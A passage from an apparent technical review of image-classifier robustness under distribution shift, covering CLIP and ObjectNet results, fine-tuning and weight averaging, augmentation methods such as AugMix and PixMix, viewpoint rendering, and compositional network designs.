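CLIP can classify pictures from class names alone, a method called zero-shot classification. It uses its text encoder's outputs for those names as the classifier's weights (*Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, 2026).

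Among models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images had closely followed accuracy on ordinary ones. CLIP's results in 2021 broke this pattern and changed expectations. ResNet-152, one of the ImageNet models, scored only 29% on ObjectNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the smaller versions of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 44.1% on ObjectNet. This version has high effective robustness because it is much more accurate than ResNet-152 on shifted images despite being less accurate on ordinary ones.

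### ObjectNet scores since 2019

The table gives accuracy on the 113 ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet. All the models except ResNet-152 are zero-shot. The scores from BASIC onwards are as listed in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the encoder in the last row.

| Model | Parameters of the image encoder | Training images | ObjectNet accuracy (%) |
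|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, tested in 2019 | 0.06 billion | 1.3 million | 29 |
| CLIP, a smaller version (2021) | 0.1 billion | 400 million | 44.1 |
| BASIC (2021) | 2.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 82.3 |
| CoCa (2022) | 1.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 82.7 |
| LiT-22B (2023) | 21.7 billion | 15 billion | 87.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (2025) | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder, largest version (2025) | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 88.2 |

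Models have closed most of the gap to people's accuracy of roughly 95% on the 113-class test. That test is easier than the full set of 313 classes, which has more wrong answers to choose from and includes objects that aren't ImageNet classes. On the full set, Perception Encoder scored 79.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 78.1%.

The rise can't all be due to more data. Perception Encoder slightly outscored LiT-22B with about a third as many training images and less than a tenth of the parameters. *SigLIP 2* (2025) attributes its gains over its predecessor to extra training tasks and active selection of training data. Using a fixed collection of 2.3 billion images, Bolya and colleagues found that training on larger images at the end raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 1.4 points over six test sets, most of them shifted. Varying the cropping and brightness of the training images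 more widely added 2.4 points on ObjectNet, even though the model had already processed billions of images.

More recent work has raised the scores of small encoders. In *MoE-ViE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built encoders that use only some of their weights for each patch of a picture. Their smallest encoder scored 74.4% on ObjectNet, against 73.6% for SigLIP 2 and 71.9% for Perception Encoder with a similar amount of computation. It needs more memory, because it has about five times as many parameters in total as either of them.

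The encoder in *DINOv3* (2025) learned from pictures without captions, so it can't classify images from class names alone. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, it scored 79.0% on ObjectNet. This score should be compared with those of other encoders tested the same way, such as Perception Encoder (80.2%) and SigLIP 2 (78.6%), rather than with the 88.2% in the table. DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, scored 66.4%.

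### The dispute over where CLIP's robustness comes from

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for CLIP's robustness: the captions in its training data, the number of images, their variety, and the presence of images like those in the tests. Which explanation is correct affects what data developers should collect.

DINOv3, which is trained without captions, does about as well on ObjectNet as the best caption-trained encoders when all of them use a linear classifier, so captions are not essential for a high score. Captions may still help. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures of photographs and drawings. More varied training data improved both, but the CLIP models were consistently more robust. Fang and others, cited by Mayilvahanan and colleagues,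 compared the effects of captions, the number of images, the loss and the source of the images, and found that the source mattered most.

That finding doesn't show which feature of the source helps. LAION, the public web collection, contains many drawings, and one popular test, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of drawings of ImageNet objects. About 3.1% of these sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, but only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION and 35% of those whose closest match there was distant.

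Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's success came from training pictures that closely matched the test pictures. They removed those matches and retrained the model, measuring similarity with an existing CLIP-style image encoder. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted any of LAION's web pictures that were more similar still. The remaining web pictures were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's were.

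CLIP scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch when trained on about 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet's training pictures. Deleting 8.3 million close matches to the test pictures from the training data lowered its score to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, would be expected to score about 14%. The close matches therefore accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point gain over that expected score, and about 85% of the gain remained.

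The ObjectNet test required deleting only 266,000 training pictures, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 43.7%. This is good evidence that CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet doesn't come from close copies of the test pictures. It is weaker evidence about poses, because the similarity measure may respond more to an object's class and style than to the direction it faces.

The experiment also left millions of other drawings in the training set. A model could no longer train on a near-copy of a particular sketch of a dog, but it could still learn from sketches of cats, horses and other dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove whole styles. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as photographs, artwork or unclear, then trained classifiers on such labels to sort the rest. They made the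 classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the pictures in each group would belong there. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million artworks.

They trained new CLIP models on different mixtures of the two groups, with 57 million images in each training set. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong style.

| Training images | Photographs | Artwork |
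|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million pieces of artwork | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When the training set contained no artwork, accuracy on artwork was less than half as high. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't close the gap. The two experiments are compatible because having some artwork in the training set explains much of CLIP's success on artwork, while close matches to the test pictures explain little of it.

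On natural test sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, however, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Its advantage on unusual poses and backgrounds therefore didn't depend on training with artwork.

### Unseen combinations of style and class

Kempf and colleagues asked whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise sketches of dogs. Their design is similar to Madan and colleagues' grid, but it varies style instead of viewing angle. They trained small CLIP models on chosen mixtures of images and tested them all on the same group of classes. Only the last training set included sketches of those classes.

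| Training pictures | Accuracy on the tested sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 19.2 |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 28.1 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9 |
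| All styles, with sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by about 10 points, even without sketches. But adding sketches of only some of the possible answers slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, treating the sketch style as a sign that the answer was one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they used sketches of classes that weren't on the answer list, this shortcut did no harm and accuracy rose. Those sketches came from a different collection, so their quality or variety may explain part of the improvement.

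The failure was much worse for Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings. One model scored 50.7% on classes whose drawings were in its training set and 1.7% on the others. A second model, trained on captions that never named the style, scored 0.7% on the others. Kempf and colleagues examined the second model and found that Quickdraw shared fewer of the model's internal steps with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. This fits Madan and colleagues' finding that useful neurons respond to a class under many conditions.

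The roadside collection with night pictures of cars but none of bicycles carries the same risk. Adding 5,000 more night pictures of cars could strengthen the link between darkness and "car". Adding night pictures of every class would be safer, even if there are fewer of each.

### How far the results apply to light, angle and occlusion

The evidence is strongest for viewing angle, because Madan and colleagues varied it directly and ObjectNet includes unusual poses. Both suggest that a model can learn to handle combinations of object and viewing angle missing from its training set if it trains on enough others. Madan and colleagues' car pictures also varied in lighting and occlusion, but the researchers didn't exclude particular kinds of lighting or occlusion from training.

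The results on artwork are only indirect evidence about night pictures and half-hidden objects. The 57 million photographs presumably included many taken at night. A comparable experiment on lighting would remove every night picture from a web collection and retrain the model. Accuracy on night pictures might fall less than accuracy on artwork did, because dusk pictures lie between day and night, while few pictures lie between a photograph and a line drawing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other kinds of shift, but say some shifts would be hard to define well enough to sort pictures by them.

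### Rare conditions and shrinking returns

Gathering more web pictures in the same way doesn't increase the share that show a rare condition. If one picture in a million shows an overturned vehicle at night, a collection of 400 million contains about 400 of them, or less than one for each of 1,000 kinds of vehicle. A collection of 10 billion would have about ten for each kind, but these pictures would still supply only a millionth of the terms in the average loss. Unusual poses are much more common, yet Abbas and Deny found that a network trained on 3.6 billion images did no better on them than one trained on 300 million.

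Returns also shrink because many new pictures resemble old ones. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed about half of a 400-million-image collection, mainly duplicates and very similar pictures, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 62.9% to 62.1%, and ObjectNet accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.8%. They then added about 1.1 million ImageNet training pictures to the remaining 200 million. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 68.7%, a far larger gain than the 200 million removed pictures had provided, but ObjectNet accuracy fell to 44.0%.

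The mixtures of photographs and artwork show a similar pattern. A model trained on random LAION pictures, roughly 8% to 14% of them artwork, scored 39.6% on artwork. Raising the share of artwork to 23% gave 40.8%, and 28% gave 42.1%. Training with no clear artwork had lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, so the first few million pieces raised accuracy much more than the next few million.

### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

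Adapting a web-trained model to a specific task can reduce its robustness. Published scores for Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 suggest that this happens easily. The table compares each model's zero-shot accuracy with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on ImageNet using the same, unchanged encoder, in per cent.

| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear classifier | ObjectNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, linear classifier |
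|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 85.4 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 78.6 |

The linear classifier gained about 4 points on ImageNet and lost 8 to 9 on ObjectNet, probably because it learned to use cues that work in ImageNet, such as an object's usual background. But the scores come from two papers, and the tests may have used different lists of possible answers, so training on ImageNet may not explain the whole drop.

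Updating the encoder as well can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning an image encoder on video substantially reduced its accuracy on still pictures. Mixing still pictures into the video training recovered part of the loss but limited the improvement on video. Their solution was to keep a copy of the original encoder and penalise the new one for moving away from it:

loss = video loss + β × (1 − cos(S, T))

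S and T are the new and old encoders' outputs for the same frame, cos measures how closely their directions match, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also froze part of the network, leaving its weights unchanged. The experiment measured general accuracy on still pictures, not robustness to changed conditions.

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned Perception Encoder on 22 million videos with detailed captions, and its ObjectNet accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2%. Those videos were much more varied than images from a single roadside camera. A team with narrow data can reduce the risk of losing accuracy by freezing the encoder, but the linear-classifier results suggest this may not be enough.

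### Averaging the weights

A partial remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) × w_before + α × w_after

The developer chooses α between 0, which gives the original model, and 1, which gives the fine-tuned one. Both models need the same architecture, and fine-tuning has to start from the original weights. For a CLIP-style model, the original classifier can be built from class names.

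In a linear classifier, averaging the weights also averages the scores. Suppose the original model scores a night-time bicycle 3.0 for "bicycle" and 2.0 for "car", while the fine-tuned model scores it 1.0 and 1.5. At α = 0.5, the averages are 2.0 and 1.75, so the averaged model correctly chooses "bicycle". For a daytime van, the original model might give 2.0 for "van" and 2.4 for "truck", and the fine-tuned model 4.0 and 1.0. The averages are 3.0 and 1.7, which keeps the improvement from fine-tuning. Averaging works in both cases because the model that is right favors the correct class by more than the other model favors the wrong one.

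A deep network has no such guarantee, because its output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging is more likely to work when fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little. Developers should try several values of α and measure accuracy on both ordinary and shifted validation pictures, then test the chosen model on pictures they didn't use to choose it. The averaged model takes no longer to run than either original. It can't be relied on to correct failures that both models share, such as not recognising a certain kind of vehicle at night.

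### Deciding which images to collect next

The first step is to make a grid of classes and conditions for the site where the system is used, with the number of training images and the measured accuracy in each cell. Empty cells that matter in use are good candidates for new pictures, provided that people can recognise the objects in such pictures. If 1,000 pictures can be collected, 50 for each of 20 poorly covered cells will usually be a better start than 1,000 for one cell.

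To choose between candidates, the team can run a small trial. It adds a few hundred training pictures of one condition, retrains the model and measures the change on separate test pictures. The benefit to overall accuracy is

share of pictures in use × rise in accuracy for that condition

The figures below are invented for the roadside camera, with 300 new training pictures in each trial.

| Condition | Share in use | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Overall gain (points) |
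|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles at night | 3% | 45% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Half-hidden cars by day | 10% | 80% | 82% | 0.2 |
| Unobstructed cars by day | 50% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 0.1 |

Adding pictures of bicycles at night gives the largest gain here. If each one cost four times as much to collect as a picture of a half-hidden car, the car pictures would give slightly more accuracy for the money, but the team might still choose bicycles because missing a cyclist is more dangerous. The team should also check accuracy on the other combinations of object and condition, since new pictures can introduce a shortcut. With 400 test pictures, a measured rise of two points could easily be chance, so confirming a small gain requires a larger test set or repeated training runs.

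Training on 100, 200 and then 300 pictures shows whether the gain in accuracy is levelling off. If accuracy barely changes from the start, the team should recheck the cause of the failure before buying more pictures.

Collecting unlabelled pictures from the site's camera costs little. The team can label and train on those on which the model is least confident, plus a random sample to catch confident mistakes. It can also use site pictures to search a large public collection for similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected 100 million web pictures for their similarity to six test sets, and a model trained on them roughly matched one trained on twice as many. They knew the tests in advance, so this doesn't show that the smaller set would be as good for other uses. A team building for one site knows its target, but it should search with pictures that aren't in its final test. Otherwise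 the search may add near-copies of the test pictures to the training set, making the test score too high.

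## Altering or rendering training images

Some scenes missing from the training set are too dangerous, rare or expensive to photograph. A roadside team would not overturn 50 vans at night to photograph them, for example. But it can edit the photographs it already has (called augmentation) or make new pictures with 3D models or an image generator.

Editing takes little work because the training program usually applies a new random edit each time it uses a photograph and keeps the original label. Using 10,000 photographs 50 times each gives 500,000 different inputs, but they still show only 10,000 scenes.

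### Brightness and colour

The simplest edits calculate each pixel's new value from its old one:

new value = a × old value + b

With b at zero, an a below 1 darkens the picture. Using a different a for red, green and blue imitates coloured light, such as the orange street lamp in the earlier example. The same formula describes fog if everything is equally far away, where a is the share of light that gets through and b is the light the fog adds. A real street has objects at many distances, so a single a makes near cars too faint or distant ones too clear.

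The developer chooses a range for a and b, and the program draws random values from it. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes training a model on each picture together with a copy with changed contrast. A weight, λ, sets how much the copy counts in the loss.

These edits work for a change of exposure or lamp colour but not for a lamp that has moved, because they leave every shadow where it was. They also imitate night poorly unless the team adds noise measured from its camera.

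### Erasing and replacing patches

Cutout covers a randomly placed square of each training picture with a constant colour. According to *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), the main motivation was occlusion. A network that often trains on buses with hidden wheels has to learn to use the windows and the surroundings as well. Random Erasing is similar but uses rectangles of random size, filled with random values.

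CutMix fills the patch with part of another training picture and divides the label in proportion to the area. If a quarter of a bus picture comes from a picture of a chair, the loss is

−0.75 × ln p(bus) − 0.25 × ln p(chair)

This at least exposes the network to occluders that add evidence for another class. But the label will still be 25% "chair" even if the patch contains only the carpet beside the chair.

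*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reports that random erasing clearly beat ordinary training on occluded pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Software added the occlusion in both training and testing, so the result is weak evidence about parked cars. The gains may also not carry over to larger pictures. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) cites a test in which Cutout did not improve classification on ImageNet.

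Erasing doesn't help much with other kinds of change either. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) notes that Cutout generally raises ordinary accuracy without ensuring robustness, while adding noise improves robustness but not ordinary accuracy.

### Style transfer, AugMix and PixMix

Style transfer replaces a photograph's colours and textures with those of another picture, often a painting, but keeps most of the outlines. Texture predicts the label less well in the altered images, so a network trained on them is more likely to rely on shape.

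Training on one degradation often teaches a network to handle only that one. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite work in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on others. Their method therefore combines many mild edits:

1. Apply one to three random edits to the photograph in a chain, such as a slight rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour levels.
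2. Make two more chains in the same way, starting from the original each time.
3. Average the three results with random weights.
4. Average the outcome with the original, again with a random weight.

If the original gets a weight of 0.4, the three chains share the remaining 60% of the final picture. Chain weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then contribute 30%, 18% and 12% of it. A long chain of edits can make a picture unrealistic, and including the original keeps it recognisable.

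AugMix makes two such pictures from each photograph and penalises the network for treating them differently. Let p₀ be its class probabilities for the original, p₁ and p₂ those for the edited versions, and M the average of all three. The loss is

−ln p₀(correct class) + λ × [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3

where KL(p‖M) is the sum of p × ln(p/M) over the classes. Suppose the network gives "van" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 and 0.3 for the edited versions, with "truck" as the only alternative. M is then 0.6 for "van", and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.14. It would be zero if all three probabilities were equal, even if they favoured the wrong class, so the network still needs the first term to learn the right answer.

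AugMix lowered the average error rate of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 29.0% to 12.5%. Cutout and CutMix raised it slightly, to about 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues left brightness, contrast, blur and noise out of AugMix's edits because the test used them, so the gain is good evidence that AugMix helps with unfamiliar corruptions. AugMix also made the networks' predictions more consistent between frames when a picture changed gradually.

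*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes photographs with more complex pictures. These are 14,230 fractals, which are patterns that repeat at different scales, and 4,700 images designed to activate particular neurons strongly. The program starts with either the original photograph or an edited copy. It then mixes in a complex picture or a newly edited copy of the photograph, by addition or multiplication, and repeats this step up to four times in total. The photograph keeps its label because a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

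On corrupted pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, PixMix lowered the error rate from 50.0% to 30.5%. AugMix lowered it to 35.4%, but Hendrycks and colleagues tested it without its penalty because the penalty needs at least three times the memory per batch.

### Results on photographs with one unusual factor

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on OOD-CV-v2. The table gives ResNet-50's classification accuracy in per cent and, in the last two columns, the mean average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector.

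| Test pictures | ResNet-50, standard | Style transfer | AugMix | PixMix | Detector, standard | Detector, PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| Weather | 71.5 | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 28.3 | 34.7 |
| Context | 65.1 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 27.0 | 31.3 |
| Texture | 67.6 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 34.6 | 38.0 |
| Occlusion | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 10.0 | 18.5 |
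| Shape | 68.7 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| Pose | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 30.4 | 32.4 |

PixMix raised classification accuracy by 4.1 points in unusual weather, 1.3 points under occlusion and 1.4 points on ordinary pictures, and left accuracy on unusual poses almost unchanged. Because accuracy rose by about the same amount on ordinary and occluded pictures, the drop from occlusion stayed at about 25 points. Only the drop from weather shrank clearly, from 12.4 points to 9.7. These gains are much smaller than those on corrupted CIFAR pictures.

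The detector gained more. Its score under occlusion nearly doubled to 18.5, which is still less than half its score on ordinary pictures. Zhao and colleagues write that augmentation slightly reduced performance on unusual shapes and poses in all their experiments, but the detector's score for poses rose by 2 points. Their description does fit a network that estimates pose. AugMix raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 55.6% in unusual weather but lowered it from 45.2% to 44.8% for unusual poses.

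### Why editing can't show another side

Editing a head-on photograph of a bus cannot reveal what its side looks like. If two buses have identical fronts, but one has windows along its side and the other has a large advertisement, their head-on photographs are the same, so any edit gives the same result for both. Weather and exposure mostly change how visible surfaces look, which an edit can roughly imitate, and an occluder only removes information about the object.

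There are a few useful exceptions. A road sign is flat, so skewing a photograph of it imitates a view from the side well. Most cars are nearly symmetrical, so the mirror image of a car seen from 30 degrees to the left resembles the view from 30 degrees to the right.

Light from a new direction is also hard to imitate, because pixels don't directly record which way each surface faces. Imitating either new lighting or a new viewing angle requires some knowledge of the object's 3D shape.

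### Retraining on failed poses

Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that fooled a network, then added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of their 30 objects to ImageNet and trained AlexNet on the combined set. The median error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those 30 objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven new objects of the same kinds, such as a different school bus.

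Because each class had only one 3D object, the network could recognise the training bus by some detail that other buses lack. The renders also had their own 30 classes and a plain grey background, so the network could tell them from the photographs by the background alone. Alcorn and colleagues suggest both explanations and think that many more 3D objects might help. Their result is a reason not to train on only one 3D model of each object, but it doesn't show that training on rendered images can't work.

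### Training on the worst viewpoints

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used ten objects for each of 100 classes, nine for training and one for testing. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a neural radiance field to pictures of each object. This is a network that can draw the object from any viewpoint.
2. Search for camera positions and angles that give the classifier a high loss.
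3. Render the object from these viewpoints and train on the renders together with photographs, in a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Update the search for one object in each class, then train again.

In step 2, the search looks for a distribution of viewpoints, p, that maximises

average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ × entropy of p

Entropy is higher when the viewpoints are more varied, so this term keeps the search from settling on a single bad angle. Models tend to fail on objects of the same class from similar viewpoints, so the program can also reuse viewpoints found for one sofa on another.

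The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary photographs and on the worst rendered views.

| Added training pictures | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | Vision transformer, photographs | Vision transformer, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Common views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Worst views found by search | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

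Searching for the worst viewpoints to render helped far more than choosing them at random, and barely lowered ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet's photographs, however, ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 37.4%. The difference between rendered and real pictures may not fully explain this small gain, since ObjectNet also has unusual backgrounds and its viewpoints are not chosen to be the worst. On MIRO, which shows 120 objects from all sides, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. On videos of five kinds of real object, it rose by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

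The method takes a lot of computing time. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, report that their search is 160 times as fast as its predecessor. Even so, they later put the time needed to train ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects at about 400 GPU hours, or 17 days on one GPU.

### Omniview-Tuning for vision-language models

In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) avoided a new search for every model by preparing one collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects. Some pictures were rendered and others came from real videos. A vision-language model wrote the captions, and the researchers told it the correct class each time because from some angles it called a couch a bed.

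Training matched images with their captions, as CLIP does, and also moved the encoder's outputs for different views of an object closer together. Comparing every pair of views would take 4,950 comparisons for an object with 100 views, so the program moved only the five outputs furthest from the object's average towards that average. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, the researchers froze the original weights and trained a small number of added ones, 6.6 million in the smallest model.

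The table gives percentage accuracy before and after this training. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are CLIP-style models, each trained on at least 2 billion web pictures. The poses come from photographs in the first version of Zhao and colleagues' benchmark.

| Model | Average of four viewpoint tests | Photographs of unusual poses | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, small | 42.8 → 52.4 | 46.9 → 52.8 | 53.6 → 45.8 |
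| OpenCLIP, large | 53.4 → 62.3 | 52.4 → 57.3 | 63.2 → 61.9 |
| MetaCLIP, small | 46.5 → 52.4 | 48.9 → 55.1 | 55.9 → 47.8 |
| MetaCLIP, large | 62.7 → 64.5 | 58.9 → 57.0 | 68.9 → 64.4 |

Much of the average gain comes from one rendered test, on which the small OpenCLIP model improved by 22.4 points. The objects in that test appear to come from a set of 3D models that also supplied training pictures, so the gain on new objects may be smaller. The strongest model, the large MetaCLIP, gained little on average and got slightly worse on photographs of unusual poses. Models with better web-scale pretraining may benefit less from this method.

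The losses elsewhere are considerable for the small models, although Ruan and colleagues describe them as minimal. The small OpenCLIP model lost 7.8 points on sketches and 10.8 on CIFAR-100. Putting a retrained encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers in words, also helped mainly with renders. By the strictest measure, the share of captions that named the object correctly rose from 20.4% to 26.4% for rendered pictures and from 46.4% to 46.5% for photographs of unusual poses.

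### Varied light and angles in rendered rooms

Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, tested whether it would help to train models on pictures more like what a child sees, which is a few rooms in many lights and from many angles. Web collections usually contain only one photograph of each scene. The researchers rebuilt 1,288 real rooms as 3D scenes and rendered them with five separate sets of lighting, five of materials and five of camera angle. For each factor, they trained on one to four sets and tested on the fifth, keeping the total number of training pictures the same.

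Training ResNet-18 on four training sets instead of one raised its accuracy from 85% to 94% under new lighting, from 64% to 89% with new materials and from 63% to 73% from new angles. Ordinary edits such as rotation, scaling and contrast changes didn't make up for having only one set of lighting or materials. Training on varied materials also prepared models for new materials better than style transfer did.

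Varying a factor in training mostly improved accuracy only for that factor. In most cases, a network trained on variety in a different factor was at least 10 points less accurate. So a team whose system fails when the light moves can't expect to fix it by rendering training images from more camera angles.

Madan and colleagues also trained networks on renders alone and tested them on 350 real photographs. Their own network scored 69%, and the best of the other networks scored 51%. But their network also used the object's surroundings and a different loss function, so the variety of the training images can't be the only reason for its higher score. The photographs came from rooms that the researchers had recreated for the renders, so accuracy would probably be lower in new rooms.

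### Pictures from an image generator

An image generator can relight a street or draw a plausible side for a bus photographed from the front without a 3D model. But it has to fill in what the photograph doesn't show, and those details are likely to be least accurate for rare objects and angles, which are the ones missing from the team's training images.

Generated pictures may also lack the flaws of real camera images, which is probably why noise harmed the network trained on them so much in the comparison described earlier. Adding measured noise and blur to them before training may reduce this problem. A sensible first trial is to mix a small share of generated pictures with photographs, because the network can learn a new shortcut if a class or condition appears only in generated pictures.

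### Edits that spoil the label

A strong edit can make the label wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tested Cutout with squares half as wide as the picture. A square that size, placed at random inside a picture 224 pixels wide, completely covers a 40-pixel bicycle in the middle about 40% of the time. The label is still "bicycle", so the network can lower its loss only by learning what usually surrounds bicycles. Erasing many small, evenly spaced squares, which *Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2022) calls Grid-Mask, is less likely to hide the whole object.

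The task also determines which edits leave the labels correct. Mirroring turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow, and changing the colour can make a ripe tomato look unripe. Before training, the team can ask people to name the objects in 300 edited pictures. If every answer is correct, the edits have probably spoiled fewer than 1% of the labels.

Augmentation can improve average performance while harming particular classes. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which augmentation hurt some classes and did little for rare ones. It also points out that developers must know in advance which changes to train for.

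### Matching the edit to the cause

The team should use the cheapest method that reproduces the change that caused the failure. Editing an existing photograph may be enough if it already contains the necessary information. If the change would bring new surfaces into view or move the shadows, the team needs a 3D model or new photographs. No training image will help if the camera's image lacks the information needed to recognize the object.

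| Diagnosed cause | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Different exposure or lamp colour | Rescale the pixel values, by colour if necessary | Colour may decide the label |
| Dim light | Darken raw frames and add measured noise | Shadows and headlights stay wrong |
| Light from a new direction | Render 3D scenes with moved lamps | Rendered materials may look unreal |
| Unusual weather | PixMix | Most of the accuracy drop may remain |
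| Occlusion | Paste in objects that occur at the site | The object may disappear completely |
| Unfamiliar viewing angle | Render several objects per class from that angle | The gain may not carry over to photographs |
| Background shortcut | Paste objects of every class onto varied backgrounds | Cut-out edges may become a new shortcut |
| Unstable answers | AugMix with its penalty | Training needs much more memory |

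The team should train one model with the new pictures and one without, then compare the two models on real photographs of the condition. If the team has only 100 such photographs, they are usually more useful for this test than for training.

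## Choosing a model structure that handles pose and occlusion

Developers can also build some of the invariance they need into the network, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples. A convolutional network already does this for position by sliding the same filters over the whole picture. Several designs extend the idea to pose and occlusion, and they have reduced errors considerably, although most tests used about a dozen classes.

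### Equivariance

A network's features are equivariant to a change if making that change to the picture alters the features in a known way:

features(T(picture)) = T′(features(picture))

T is the change, such as a shift of three pixels, and T′ is a fixed rule that depends only on T. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the features unchanged.

Suppose a filter responds to a van's wheels at positions 5 and 12. If the van shifts three pixels to the right, the filter responds at 8 and 15, so T′ is also a shift of three. The sum of the responses over all positions stays the same, so it is invariant. This holds exactly as long as the van stays inside the picture and the network doesn't subsample its responses.

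A network can handle quarter turns of an image consistently if it applies every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the responses turn with it and move from each orientation to the next, so the largest response over all positions and orientations stays the same. This equivariance is only approximate for a 30-degree turn, which doesn't map pixels exactly onto pixels. Complete invariance to rotation can also be harmful, because the network couldn't tell a 6 from a 9.

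No such rule exists for rotation in depth. The two buses described earlier, with identical fronts but different sides, would have the same features when seen head-on, so a fixed rule for a 90-degree turn would predict the same features for both side views. The rule could hold only if the features encoded nothing that differs between the two sides. To handle rotation in depth, a network therefore has to learn what objects of that class usually look like from other angles.

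### CompositionalNets

Turning an object in depth also changes where its visible parts appear in the image. A car's tyres appear in different places from the front and from the side, so a single template of part positions fits a class badly. In *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) therefore gave each class four templates. They grouped the training pictures by their patterns of parts, which roughly separated the viewpoints without pose labels.

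Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, built these templates into a single network, called a CompositionalNet. It replaces the last layers of an ordinary convolutional network and has four components:

1. The convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each scaled to length 1.
2. A dictionary holds typical feature vectors, μ₁ to μ_K, found by clustering those of the training pictures. Many correspond to recognisable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel.
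3. Each class y has a template for each of four poses m. The template gives a weight α to every dictionary entry at every position, according to how often that entry occurs there.
4. Five occluder models give weights to the same dictionary entries. They come from pictures without any of the target objects, and their weights are the same at every position because an obstacle can be anywhere.

For a feature vector f at position i, the likelihood under a template is

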